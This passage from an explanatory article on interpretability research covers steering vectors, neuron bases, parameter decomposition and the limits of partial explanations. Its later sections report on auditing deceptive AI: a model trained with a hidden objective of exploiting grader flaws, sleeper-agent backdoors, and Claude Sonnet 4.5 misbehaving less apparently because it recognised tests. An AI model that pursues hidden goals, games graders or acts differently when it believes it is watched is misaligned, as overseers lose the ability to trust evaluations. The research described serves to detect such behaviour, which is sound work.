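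John Hewitt, who with Percy Liang introduced control tasks for probes, wanted counterexamples that involved common language models and ordinary steering goals. In November 2026 he published two experiments, each testing one of Olah's two claims.

The first looked for one direction v and four strengths, such that adding

α₁v, α₂v, α₃v or α₄v

would each produce a different behaviour and none of the other three. One of the behaviours was negative sentiment. Asked to write a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop, for example, the steered model should write something gloomy, and another language model judges whether it did. Hewitt found such a direction. If intensity were scaling, a larger dose should have produced more gloom, but here it produced a different behaviour.

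The second experiment found two vectors, v₁ and v₂, that each steer for a different behaviour. Their sum steered for a third, unrelated behaviour. If the vectors' effects added, the sum should have produced both of the original behaviours.

Hewitt trained these vectors by gradient descent instead of computing them from average activations. The training adjusted them so that the steered model would assign high probability to example responses with the intended behaviour. The objective also included a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, to limit unwanted changes to the model's predictions.

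An ordinary MLP layer is capable of both effects. Suppose three neurons read the same direction with different thresholds, and a later part of the network computes

ReLU(α − 1) − 2 ReLU(α − 2) + ReLU(α − 3)

This is 1 when α is 2 and 0 when α is below 1 or above 3, so it can trigger a behaviour only within one band of strengths. Other neurons can do the same for other bands. The first layer of the XOR network described earlier is enough to produce the second effect. Turning on both inputs silences the units for A alone and B alone and activates a third unit, which could lead to behaviour unrelated to either. These arrangements make Hewitt's results easier to understand, although the experiments do not show that language models contain them.

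### Are optimised vectors natural?

A defender of the hypothesis can object that Hewitt's vectors are artificial. A steering vector has thousands of adjustable numbers, and gradient descent may find a combination that produces a behaviour without matching anything the network normally represents. Olah's claims are about features, so they would not cover such a vector.

Hewitt anticipates this objection and sees no reason to regard the usual alternatives as more natural. Optimised vectors steer better than differences of averages and damage the quality of the text less. Averages of activations are also odd objects. The average of the seven days, for instance, is the centre of the circle, which represents no day. Hewitt asks anyone who relies on the distinction to define "natural" and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples, but accepts that such a definition may exist.

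The point about performance is the weakest part of this reply, because a vector can control a model well through a route the model doesn't normally use, as successful fact edits seem to do. The rest is harder to dismiss. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, took steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma 2 2B, produced by four different methods, and expressed them in terms of a sparse autoencoder's latents. The latent for the intended concept was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, which was no better than chance. So the steering vectors, the autoencoder's latents, or both fail to represent the concepts. In any of these cases, the result doesn't support using latents as the standard of naturalness.

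A definition could start from the activations that ordinary text produces. Researchers could check whether these activations ever extend along v by the amounts α₁ to α₄, and whether the matching behaviour follows when they do. If they reached only one of the four strengths, the other three effects would show how the network responds to unfamiliar inputs, but not how it represents concepts. Gupta and colleagues ran checks of this kind on the weekday circle, and the regions between the days failed.

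Even if Hewitt's vectors failed such a check, the experiments would undermine the common inference that if a vector produces some behaviour, its direction represents the corresponding concept. In the first experiment, that inference would assign four concepts to one direction. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear, but recommends evaluating each intervention thoroughly instead of relying on linearity to predict its effects.

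### What could replace a list of directions

Engels and colleagues propose a modest change to the superposition hypothesis. They write an activation as

x = Σᵢ Vᵢ fᵢ

where each Vᵢ is a matrix with a few columns and fᵢ holds the feature's coordinates. If every Vᵢ has one column, this is the usual sum of directions. For weekdays, Vᵢ has two columns and fᵢ is a point on the circle.

The search for features then becomes a search for subspaces and the shapes within them. Rotating the two axes of the weekday plane by 20° changes both directions but not the plane or the circle, so differences between dictionaries in their choice of axes would no longer matter. This search might have a unique answer, but it is not yet a working method, because the test for irreducibility is purely statistical and doesn't measure how the network uses a feature. Engels and colleagues also found few interpretable examples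 beyond the calendar, and could not tell whether others were rare or their search had missed them.

Subspaces would not be enough for onion representations, in which all the tokens share the same dimensions. A dictionary entry would need a direction and a range of lengths. For example, the entry for "A in second place" would be the direction e_A at about a tenth of full size.

If language models routinely processed directions as they process Hewitt's vectors, researchers could still write every activation as a sum of directions, because the algebra always allows it, but those directions would have no fixed meanings. A direction might mean one thing at strength 2, another at strength 5, and a third when a second direction was also active. The number of entries in a list of directions would depend on how many such conditions researchers chose to distinguish, so there would be no definite list.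 Allowing arbitrary non-linear descriptions would not solve this, because almost any algorithm can then be made to fit.

Nobody has shown how often language models treat directions this way on ordinary text.

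## Can neurons or weight components serve as the basis instead?

Instead of learning a list of directions, researchers could use the parts a network already has, most obviously the neurons in its MLP layers. Many researchers gave up on neurons because so many seemed polysemantic, but in 2026 several groups argued that giving up on them was a mistake.

Neuron i multiplies a fixed output vector oᵢ by its activation aᵢ, and the layer's output is the sum over all its neurons (plus a constant in some models):

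MLP(h) = Σᵢ aᵢoᵢ

A list of a layer's neurons describes the layer exactly and is the same for everyone who studies the network. No learned dictionary has either property. But a list of a computer's transistors is also complete and unique, and it wouldn't explain the spreadsheet program running on them. Researchers disagree about whether single neurons mean anything.

The nonlinearity in an MLP gives some reason to expect features to line up with neurons, because it gives the hidden layer natural axes, which the residual stream lacks. Suppose two neurons receive the inputs (1, −1). ReLU turns these into (1, 0). If we first rotate the inputs by 45°, they become (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1), so the rotated layer computes something different. Almost the only changes that preserve what a ReLU layer computes are reordering its neurons and scaling a neuron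 up while shrinking its output vector to match. Researchers call such axes a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture makes features more likely to line up with them. It doesn't guarantee this, and a network with too few neurons can still do better by using one neuron to represent two features.

Most recent language models use gated neurons, whose activation is a product:

aᵢ = SiLU(gᵢ · h) × (wᵢ · h)

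SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU. When the gate's input gᵢ · h is far below zero, the neuron is nearly off. When it is above zero, the activation has the sign of wᵢ · h, so the neuron can add or subtract its output vector. Many researchers interpret the two signs separately and call them the neuron's poles.

### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether a circuit needs more neurons than autoencoder latents for the same task. They used Llama 3.1 8B and sentences that call for a singular or plural verb, such as "The secretaries near the cars", which takes "have", not "has". They ranked units by their estimated effect on the logit difference between the two verbs, using 300 pairs of sentences. Then they kept the highest-ranked units, set the others to their averages, and tested the resulting circuit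 on 40 new pairs.

Neurons looked worse than latents in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP's output, which belong to the residual stream, where no axis is special. When Arora and colleagues used the activations before the output matrix instead, the circuits shrank by a factor of about 100. A better way of estimating effects closed the remaining gap with latents. This method holds the attention patterns, gates and normalisation fixed at their values for the prompt, much as attribution graphs do, and takes a gradient through the rest of the model. A circuit of about 200 neurons, out of about 459,000 at each token, kept almost all of the model's preference for the right verb, and setting those neurons to their average values removed almost all of it.

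The connections were much less sparse. Among the top 1,000 neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to get above 80% faithfulness. A diagram with that many connections is too large for a person to read, unlike a list of 200 neurons.

The researchers also used the chat version of the model to repeat Lindsey and colleagues' study of how a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Automatic tracing found 257 neurons, and the researchers picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups like those in the original study, including Texas, capitals and "say Austin". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. Steering changed the top answer for every group except the one for the concept of a state. For most of 50 similar questions, steering a single neuron could switch the top answer from the capital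 to the state.

The steering results are better evidence than the six groups. Arora and colleagues knew which categories to expect and chose 23 neurons out of 257, so some resemblance was likely. The labels are also imprecise. One neuron in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". The researchers say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

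### Does a typical neuron have one job?

Nick Cammarata, who wrote *Zoom In* with Olah and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, made a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026. The essay argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers misread the examples that persuaded them to give up on neurons.

The most famous of these is the neuron for cat faces and the fronts of cars in InceptionV1, an image model from 2014. The essay describes in more detail a circuit from the same model, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Olah and Cammarata had thought this was superposition, and that the network stored "car" in a combination of dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

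Cammarata then retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret in the original, but 99% to 100% were in the new version. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Neurons in the smallest versions stood for broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for cars of many kinds, where a large one has several for specific kinds. If networks handled a shortage of neurons by packing unrelated features together, the smallest versions should have been the hardest to interpret.

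This is good evidence that image models of this sort don't have to be polysemantic, but a new network can't show why the old one was. Cammarata also retrained the original architecture and tracked its least interpretable neurons during training. He found that they began responding to related features rather than arbitrary additional ones. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* had reported in 2024 that sparse autoencoders could split some of the model's polysemantic neurons into more consistent features. That result fits either account, since an autoencoder could also split a neuron that responds to several related features.

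For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. In these audits, about 90% of poles had a single main job, though many also had minor related uses. About 7% had two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the other 2% to 4%. In earlier work, by contrast, the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

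Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends a lot on what we mean by one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this growth recursive generalisation. Each step makes sense, but a series of such steps can connect almost any two things, and someone who knew only about "iy" and "do it yourself" might well call the neuron polysemantic. A fair test would ask people who don't know a neuron's history to judge it alongside random directions. When Bolukbasi and colleagues did something like this with BERT, annotators found patterns in most of the random directions too.

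The estimate also depends on how weak an activation must be before researchers ignore it. Cammarata describes a Titanic neuron that also activates, more weakly, on other voyages and steam engines. Some of its activations seemed unrelated but came just before the word "boat", which the labelling tool missed because it looked only at earlier text. Cammarata warns against relying too heavily on the 90% figure, and says it was included because early reviewers wanted at least a rough number.

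### How many neurons does one token need?

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) complements Cammarata's essay with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, instead of one large one, and a router chooses a few for each token. When Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neuron activations to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

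That 2.9% rise in loss is small compared with the rise learned dictionaries cause. If loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, as in the earlier example, it is equivalent to training with about 1.8 times less compute (1.029²⁰ ≈ 1.8). Replacing a single layer's activations in GPT-4 with the output of Gao and colleagues' autoencoder was equivalent to training with ten times less. But the comparison favors neurons, because the neurons that remain keep their exact activations, while an autoencoder has to reconstruct all of the layer's activations.

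All of these figures come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, measuring how many neurons each model needs per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary (dense) models, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%.

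| Dense family | Range of sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

For someone reading an explanation, the number of neurons in it matters more than their share of the total. The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers and needs about 4,600 neurons per layer for each token, whereas Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries used fewer than 300 latents per token. However, latents describe the model only approximately, while neurons describe it exactly. The two neuron studies don't really conflict, because the circuit of 200 neurons accounts for one choice between two verbs, while a low overall loss depends on everything the model predicts about the next token.

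The original 7.8% also excludes the one expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. Inneratom-ai calculates that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons once that expert is included. If one ranks all the neurons together instead, 12% are enough. The model is still sparse, but less so than the original figure suggests.

The router may make neurons look more selective than they are. Suppose a neuron responds to both French and legal text, but the router sends its expert only French. Its activations would make it look like a French neuron. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the selectivity in those models therefore comes from the sorting. Because the router is part of the network, a neuron that only ever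 receives French does have a narrow function in use, but this is not a reason to expect equally selective neurons in a dense model. The group has not yet run this check on the model Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

### Can a description predict a neuron's behaviour?

A neuron could matter only rarely and still be impossible to describe. Tigges and colleagues therefore traced what drives each neuron's activations and which later neurons use its output, and grouped similar cases into what they call modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one whose causal effect far outweighed the rest. Some neurons were truly polysemantic. The researchers also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions, which they tested in three ways:

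- A language model used the description to tell text on which the neuron fires from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- A model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Using these predictions repaired 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, measured against the most that could be repaired.
- A model wrote new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

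The 95% figure is the least impressive of these results, because random text is an easy comparison. The description "French" would pass that test even for a neuron that fires only on French contracts. Repairing the model's predictions is harder, since a vague description would put activations on the wrong tokens. Writing text that activates the neuron more strongly than any previous example is hard to do by luck, but it tests only what activates the neuron most.

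A neuron's strongest activations may not be typical. Oikarinen and Weng found in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* that a neuron's highest range of activations accounts for very little of its causal effect, and that the inputs behind lower activations are often very different from those behind the highest. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations or below the 3rd. These findings could both be true of the same neuron, because the top 3% includes far more than the ten or twenty examples that people usually read. In a corpus of 10 billion tokens, it contains 300 million tokens, and those few examples may be unusual among them.

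The choice of texts also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that people want interpretability mainly for behaviour they did not expect, and asks what texts the Goodfire results came from. The post suggests testing neurons on gibberish, on attempts to get round a model's safety training, and on patterns that the model can learn only from the prompt. It also proposes that any explanation should tell us more about what the model will do than reading the prompt would. The post reports no experiments, so it gives a reason to want more evidence rather than evidence against neurons.

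### What a neuron adds

Most neuron labels describe the inputs that make a neuron fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) instead examines what neurons contribute to the output.

Their tool, the J-lens, translates a neuron's output vector into words. As Elie, in *J-space, open models*, explains it, one nudges the residual stream at some layer, records how the final layer moves, and averages over many texts. This gives a matrix J of the layer's typical influence. With U as the unembedding matrix,

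token scores = U J (aᵢoᵢ)

shows which tokens neuron i makes more likely.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on text about the Gospel writer John. In both cases it promotes the token "John", although it looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs. Its automated description doesn't mention John.

Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is close to a direct test of superposition among neurons. If a neuron's output vector contained parts of both "cat" and "car", the neuron would add a little "car" every time a cat appeared, and other neurons would have to cancel it. If neurons normally worked this way, mixed contributions should be common.

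The result can still be ambiguous. A program and an evangelist may share only the name John, and a later layer can distinguish them only by using other neurons. Translating everything into tokens may also hide contributions that don't favour any particular word. One neuron is also seldom a complete explanation. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented concepts related to that fact.

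### Crowded streams and uncrowded neurons

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from polysemantic neurons, which people often treat as the same thing. Either can occur without the other. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks that typical language models have superposition without polysemantic neurons. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, but not among MLP neurons.

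One reason is that space is much scarcer in the stream. In a model with four layers, 3,072 neurons in each and a residual stream of 768 dimensions, 12,288 neurons share the stream, or 16 for every dimension. Another reason is noise. Features that overlap in the stream interfere slightly, and a neuron can filter out slight interference by staying off until its input passes a threshold. If features also overlapped among the neurons, there would be interference at every step, and Linsefors doubts that correcting the errors would be worthwhile.

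These arguments describe what an efficient network would do, and training may not find the efficient arrangement. But they show how dictionaries could still be useful even if the neuron results are right. Attention heads have no neurons and read the residual stream directly, and probes and steering vectors also work on the stream directly. If features overlap there, researchers who understood every neuron would still need a way to decompose the stream into features.

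### Dividing up the weights

Parameter decomposition tries to cover attention and MLPs with one method by dividing up a network's weights instead of its activations. The simplest useful piece of a weight matrix is a rank-one matrix, the product of a column u and a row vᵀ. Applied to an activation h, it gives

(uvᵀ)h = (v · h)u

so it reads how far h extends along v and writes that much of u. A neuron's output weights are a special case, in which v picks out a single neuron and u is that neuron's output vector. In general v can combine many neurons, and in an attention matrix u or v can run across several heads.

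Any matrix W is a sum of such pieces,

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … = UVᵀ

but never in only one way. For any invertible R, UVᵀ is also (UR)(R⁻¹Vᵀ), the same freedom that makes dictionaries ambiguous. Researchers therefore have to say what makes one division better than another.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which divides a network into components that must add up to the original weights. For each input, the method keeps only the components with the largest estimated effect on the output and trains them to reproduce the whole network's output. Every component is as large as the network itself, so 100 components take 100 times the memory of the original network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses rank-one components instead and trains a separate function to predict which ones are necessary for each input. *Decomposition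 of Small Transformer Models* (2025) briefly describes a third method, which reconstructs gradients for individual inputs rather than the weights.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, developed the stochastic method into one they call VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition). For each token, a trained function gives every piece c an importance g_c between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies each piece by a number m_c anywhere between g_c and 1:

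W′ = Σ_c m_c u_c v_cᵀ, with g_c ≤ m_c ≤ 1

The method treats any part of the network's weights that the pieces don't add up to as one more piece. A piece with an importance of 1 has to stay as it is, while a piece with an importance of 0 can be scaled by any multiplier from 0 to 1. The method picks some of these multipliers at random and searches for others that change the output most. Training makes the importances as small as possible while keeping the network's output nearly the same. It also penalises pieces that many inputs need, so that unrelated jobs don't end up in one piece.

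The damaging multipliers are meant to detect pieces that cancel. Suppose a network contains a single weight of 1, described as 1 + 5 − 5. Removing the 5 and the −5 together changes nothing, so under a simple test they would count as unimportant. But removing only the −5 turns the weight into 6. A search for the most damaging combination will find this, and training then has to drop the invented pair or count both pieces as important.

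The same requirement makes it hard to split one mechanism into many narrow versions. A dictionary can replace "animal" with "dog" and "other animal" because only one latent has to be active at a time. In VPD, pieces that an input does not need may still be switched on, so spare copies of a mechanism would make the output too large. In the experiments, VPD did not use more pieces when allowed up to four times as many, whereas transcoders used more latents when more were available.

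### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues report that parameter decomposition has recovered known mechanisms in toy networks, including some that don't line up with neurons or attention heads. Their own test used a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition had room for 38,912 pieces but used about 10,000, and each token needed an average of 205.

Linsefors, who also worked on the project, counts this as evidence for uncrowded neurons, since the MLP pieces in use are fewer than the model's 12,288 neurons. This evidence is suggestive, but it would be stronger if the pieces reproduced the model better. With every piece fully on, the model's loss was 2.72, against 2.71 for the original. With unneeded pieces set at random, the loss was 2.84, which the original model had reached after about 27% of its training. With only the needed pieces on, it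 was between 2.94 and 3.02, which the original had reached after 8% to 12% of its training. The figure for Gao and colleagues' autoencoder was similar, at 10%, but the autoencoder replaced one layer of a much larger model, while VPD replaced every layer of a small one.

The researchers then looked for the pieces behind individual predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Six pieces are enough to produce "her". Four of them carry the information that a princess is female to the next token, and the other two respond to "lost" by promoting a pronoun. With only these six on, the probability rises to 0.895. This doesn't establish that the six pieces are the mechanism. When the researchers set all the other pieces to the most damaging values they could find, the probability fell below 0.0005. Under the same kind of test, a graph of 150 pieces kept the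 probability at 0.443.

The larger graph presumably includes pieces that stop the model from predicting something else, which the smaller one doesn't need because everything else is switched off. Most of the larger graph's 150 pieces were not specific to princesses, since 95 of them also appeared in the 160-piece graph for "The prince lost". Weight pieces can also be polysemantic. One of the six responds to female names and words about women, but also in various other contexts, some scientific.

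Even the full decomposition fails if the search for damaging settings runs long enough. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. They don't think a decomposition should withstand every attack, because an attacker can combine small amounts of interference that never add up in normal use. But they have no principle for deciding how much it should withstand, so whether a piece counts as unimportant depends partly on how thorough the search was.

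The researchers also took a piece that fires at the start of an emoticon and edited its write direction by hand to promote the letter "o". The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects, and the researchers say they chose an easy case. A commenter on the LessWrong post about the paper noted that the method relies on different inputs needing different pieces, so it has little basis for separating circuits in the same layer if they are all active on every token.

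### Do separate decompositions agree?

Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with a different random seed, matched each vector with the most similar one from the other run, and averaged the cosine similarities. They did the same for transcoders. Some of these were trained, like VPD, to preserve the model's output, and others were trained in the usual way to match each layer's activations.

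| What they compared | Average similarity between runs |
|---|---|
| VPD write directions (u) | 0.48 |
| VPD read directions (v) | 0.52 |
| Whole VPD pieces (uvᵀ) | 0.28 |
| Whole VPD pieces before training | 0.01 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on the output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on the output | 0.35 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on activations | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on activations | 0.61 |

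Whole pieces score lower partly because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their write and read directions, and 0.48 × 0.52 is about 0.25. Still, VPD's results are far less consistent across runs than those of ordinary transcoders. The number of pieces in use stayed about the same regardless of capacity, but two runs with the same capacity found largely different pieces.

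The researchers say that agreement between runs is desirable but matters less than whether the pieces match what the network does. They suspect that no single correct decomposition exists, and that a range of decompositions may be equally faithful to the network. Low agreement doesn't prove this, since the decomposition's limited accuracy makes it quite possible that both runs stopped short of a better answer.

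A network's neurons are fixed, so researchers don't have to train anything to find them, but they still have to decide which activations are too weak to count, which neurons to group together and what to call the groups. Training models in which most weights are zero can make their components simpler, and *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) treats even single weights as units of explanation in such models. This helps with networks built to be understood, but not with those already in use.

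## What can an incomplete or non-unique explanation be used for?

Nobody has a complete explanation of a large language model, and researchers can rarely show that a partial explanation is the only one that fits. How much this matters depends on the use. People may want to detect a known property, such as harmful intent in a request, or steer a model towards or away from a behaviour. They may also want to find a problem nobody has thought of, or rule one out.

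Researchers can check a detector by counting its mistakes on labelled examples, without knowing why it works, although it may stop working when the inputs change. They can check steering by reading what the steered model writes. An explanation that points to an unexpected problem is useful once other evidence confirms the problem, even if the explanation leaves out a lot. But an incomplete explanation isn't enough to rule a problem out, because the problem could be in the part it omits.

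Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. An audit would find such an objective with probability s, and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the remaining chance of a hidden objective is

0.1(1 − s) / (0.9 + 0.1(1 − s))

With s = 0.5, the chance falls only from 10% to 5.3%, and reducing it to 0.1% requires s = 0.99. But if the audit does find an objective, that shows the objective exists, even if s was only 0.05. Auditors can estimate s by planting objectives in test models, but the estimate will be too high if planted objectives are easier to find than real ones. A dictionary that lacks latents for two in five London boroughs could easily lack one for a rare kind of deceit.

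Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that superposition and the errors in current tools prevent very confident conclusions, even if models can't deliberately disguise their thoughts. Nanda is optimistic about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned, but adds that "failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Whatever the Odds*).

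An incomplete explanation can support a guarantee that a network will avoid a bad outcome if the explanation covers every way that outcome could occur. Compact proofs work this way, although their guarantees become too loose to be useful when much of the network is unexplained.

### Why non-uniqueness harms understanding more than prediction

The earlier example of dogs and other animals had two perfect dictionaries, one with latents for "animal" and "dog", the other with latents for "non-dog animal" and "dog, including animal". Either dictionary can detect texts about animals, the first through its "animal" latent and the second by checking whether either latent is active. But the two dictionaries suggest opposite answers to the question of whether the network has a general concept of an animal.

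Steering falls somewhere in between. The "animal" latent and the "non-dog animal" latent have the same direction, so adding it has the same effect whatever the label. A researcher who believed the second label would expect the steered model to avoid dogs, which it might not do.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define a mechanistic explanation as one that is about the model itself, describes parts that really exist in it ("ontic"), traces the causal steps from input to output, and is falsifiable. They call an explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer, so reproducing the output isn't enough. A detector with a known error rate is falsifiable but doesn't trace causal steps, so it isn't a mechanistic explanation by this definition, and neither are many of the field's most useful tools.

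### Tests against simple methods

If a dictionary's latents match a model's concepts, they should make those concepts easier to detect and steer. In early 2025, several groups compared sparse autoencoders with methods that aren't designed to explain the model.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained probes on Gemma 2 9B for 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. The probes used either the raw activations or the 16 or 128 autoencoder latents that differed most between the two classes. To avoid choosing methods with hindsight, the researchers picked whichever did best on validation data for each task, then applied it to new data. With plenty of training data, they picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the tasks, and their results were slightly worse on average than when they excluded autoencoder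 probes from the choice.

The researchers had expected autoencoders to help more in difficult conditions, since a good list of concepts should narrow the search. They tried training sets as small as two examples, unbalanced classes, and sets in which up to half the labels were wrong, but found no meaningful average gain in any of them. Autoencoder probes also often did worse than ordinary ones when the researchers changed the test inputs, for example by changing the language of the text or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Latents helped expose faults in the datasets, but so did simpler methods.

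Google DeepMind's team reported a similar failure in March 2025. It trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests, then tested them on unfamiliar requests, including jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). Ordinary linear probes did almost perfectly, while probes restricted to a few autoencoder latents did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. Nanda, Engels and colleagues recall in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the team had predicted the opposite, reasoning that a classifier built from interpretable parts should be more robust.

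Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested detection and steering with 500 concepts at each of four places in two Gemma 2 models. For each concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, they had 72 example responses that contained it and 72 that didn't, at a cost of less than a cent. A language model graded each steered response from 0 to 2 for containing the concept (c), following the user's instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean,

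3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

which is 0 if any grade is 0. A fluent response about the bridge that ignored the question would therefore get nothing, where an ordinary average would give it 1.33.

In the benchmark, asking the model to include the concept worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. The difference between average activations was among the best methods for detection. Autoencoders were not competitive at either task. But the benchmark took its concepts from automated descriptions of the autoencoders' own latents, and those descriptions can be wrong. If a latent that responds only to the word "trainers" were described as representing people who train others, it would fail a test of that concept, even if its direction were useful for something else.

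In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found that the choice of latents and labels mattered. When they selected and labelled latents with a supervised procedure, autoencoders came close to LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, on the same benchmark. The dictionaries therefore contained useful directions, though supervision gives up part of an autoencoder's main advantage, which is that it needs no labelled examples.

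Neurons can be used without training a dictionary. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons using the texts that activate them, their automated descriptions and the tokens they promote. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. A trained classifier is therefore usually the better choice for a company that has labelled examples of what it wants to detect, while neurons are more attractive when it has only a description.

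A direction that works for detection doesn't necessarily work for steering. The probe for sleeper agents described earlier distinguished triggered prompts from normal ones almost perfectly. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues built probe directions from the same kind of questions and tried to use them to switch off the backdoors in 16 models. These directions worked no better than random ones. A direction computed from the trigger did better, but someone who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know the trigger.

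### Looking for something without a name

Almost all the methods that beat autoencoders need labelled examples, or at least a name for the target. Auditors looking for an unexpected problem have neither, and the evidence for partial tools is better in this kind of search.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit known flaws in the systems that grade answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without being told what was wrong with it. Three found the objective using autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed. The experiment shows that auditors can find a planted objective without anything close to a complete explanation. It doesn't isolate the contribution of autoencoders, because the successful teams also had the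 training data.

A tool that translates activations into words has since helped in audits of language models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in prose and another to rebuild the activation from the description. AI agents with this tool did better than baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without its training data. In Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

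These descriptions are not unique, since many different paragraphs could help rebuild the same activation. Training also directly rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings by other means, such as changing the prompt. A false description wastes some of an auditor's time, but a monitor that raised an alarm whenever a description mentioned deceit would need much more reliable descriptions.

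Models that recognise tests also provide the clearest example of useful steering. Nanda and colleagues recount that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, apparently because it had become much better at recognising them. When Anthropic's researchers computed a steering vector for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Autoencoders, despite years of work on them, did not produce a better vector.

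Subtracting a large vector might cause misbehaviour by damaging the model, which Nanda and colleagues call a core problem for such experiments. Random vectors of the same size can serve as a control, though they may do less damage than a vector the model actually uses. Even if the misbehaviour rate had stayed at 0%, that would not have shown the model was safe, because the steering only partly suppressed its awareness.

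Partial explanations can also show that a safety measure did less than it seemed to. Some developers try to make models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, then check that the models fail questions about it. Using questions about cybersecurity, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron before and after such training. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, through mechanisms resembling a backdoor. Testing only the models' answers would have missed this, and the researchers found it without understanding the whole model.

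### The move to pragmatic interpretability

Google DeepMind's team saw such cases as a reason to stop making complete reverse engineering its main goal. Nanda and colleagues announced the change in December 2025 and called the new approach pragmatic interpretability. Researchers choose a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, find a task on today's models that measures progress on it, and start with the simplest method that might work. They can still work on understanding models this way, for example by predicting the smallest prompt change that will stop a model from acting deceptively.

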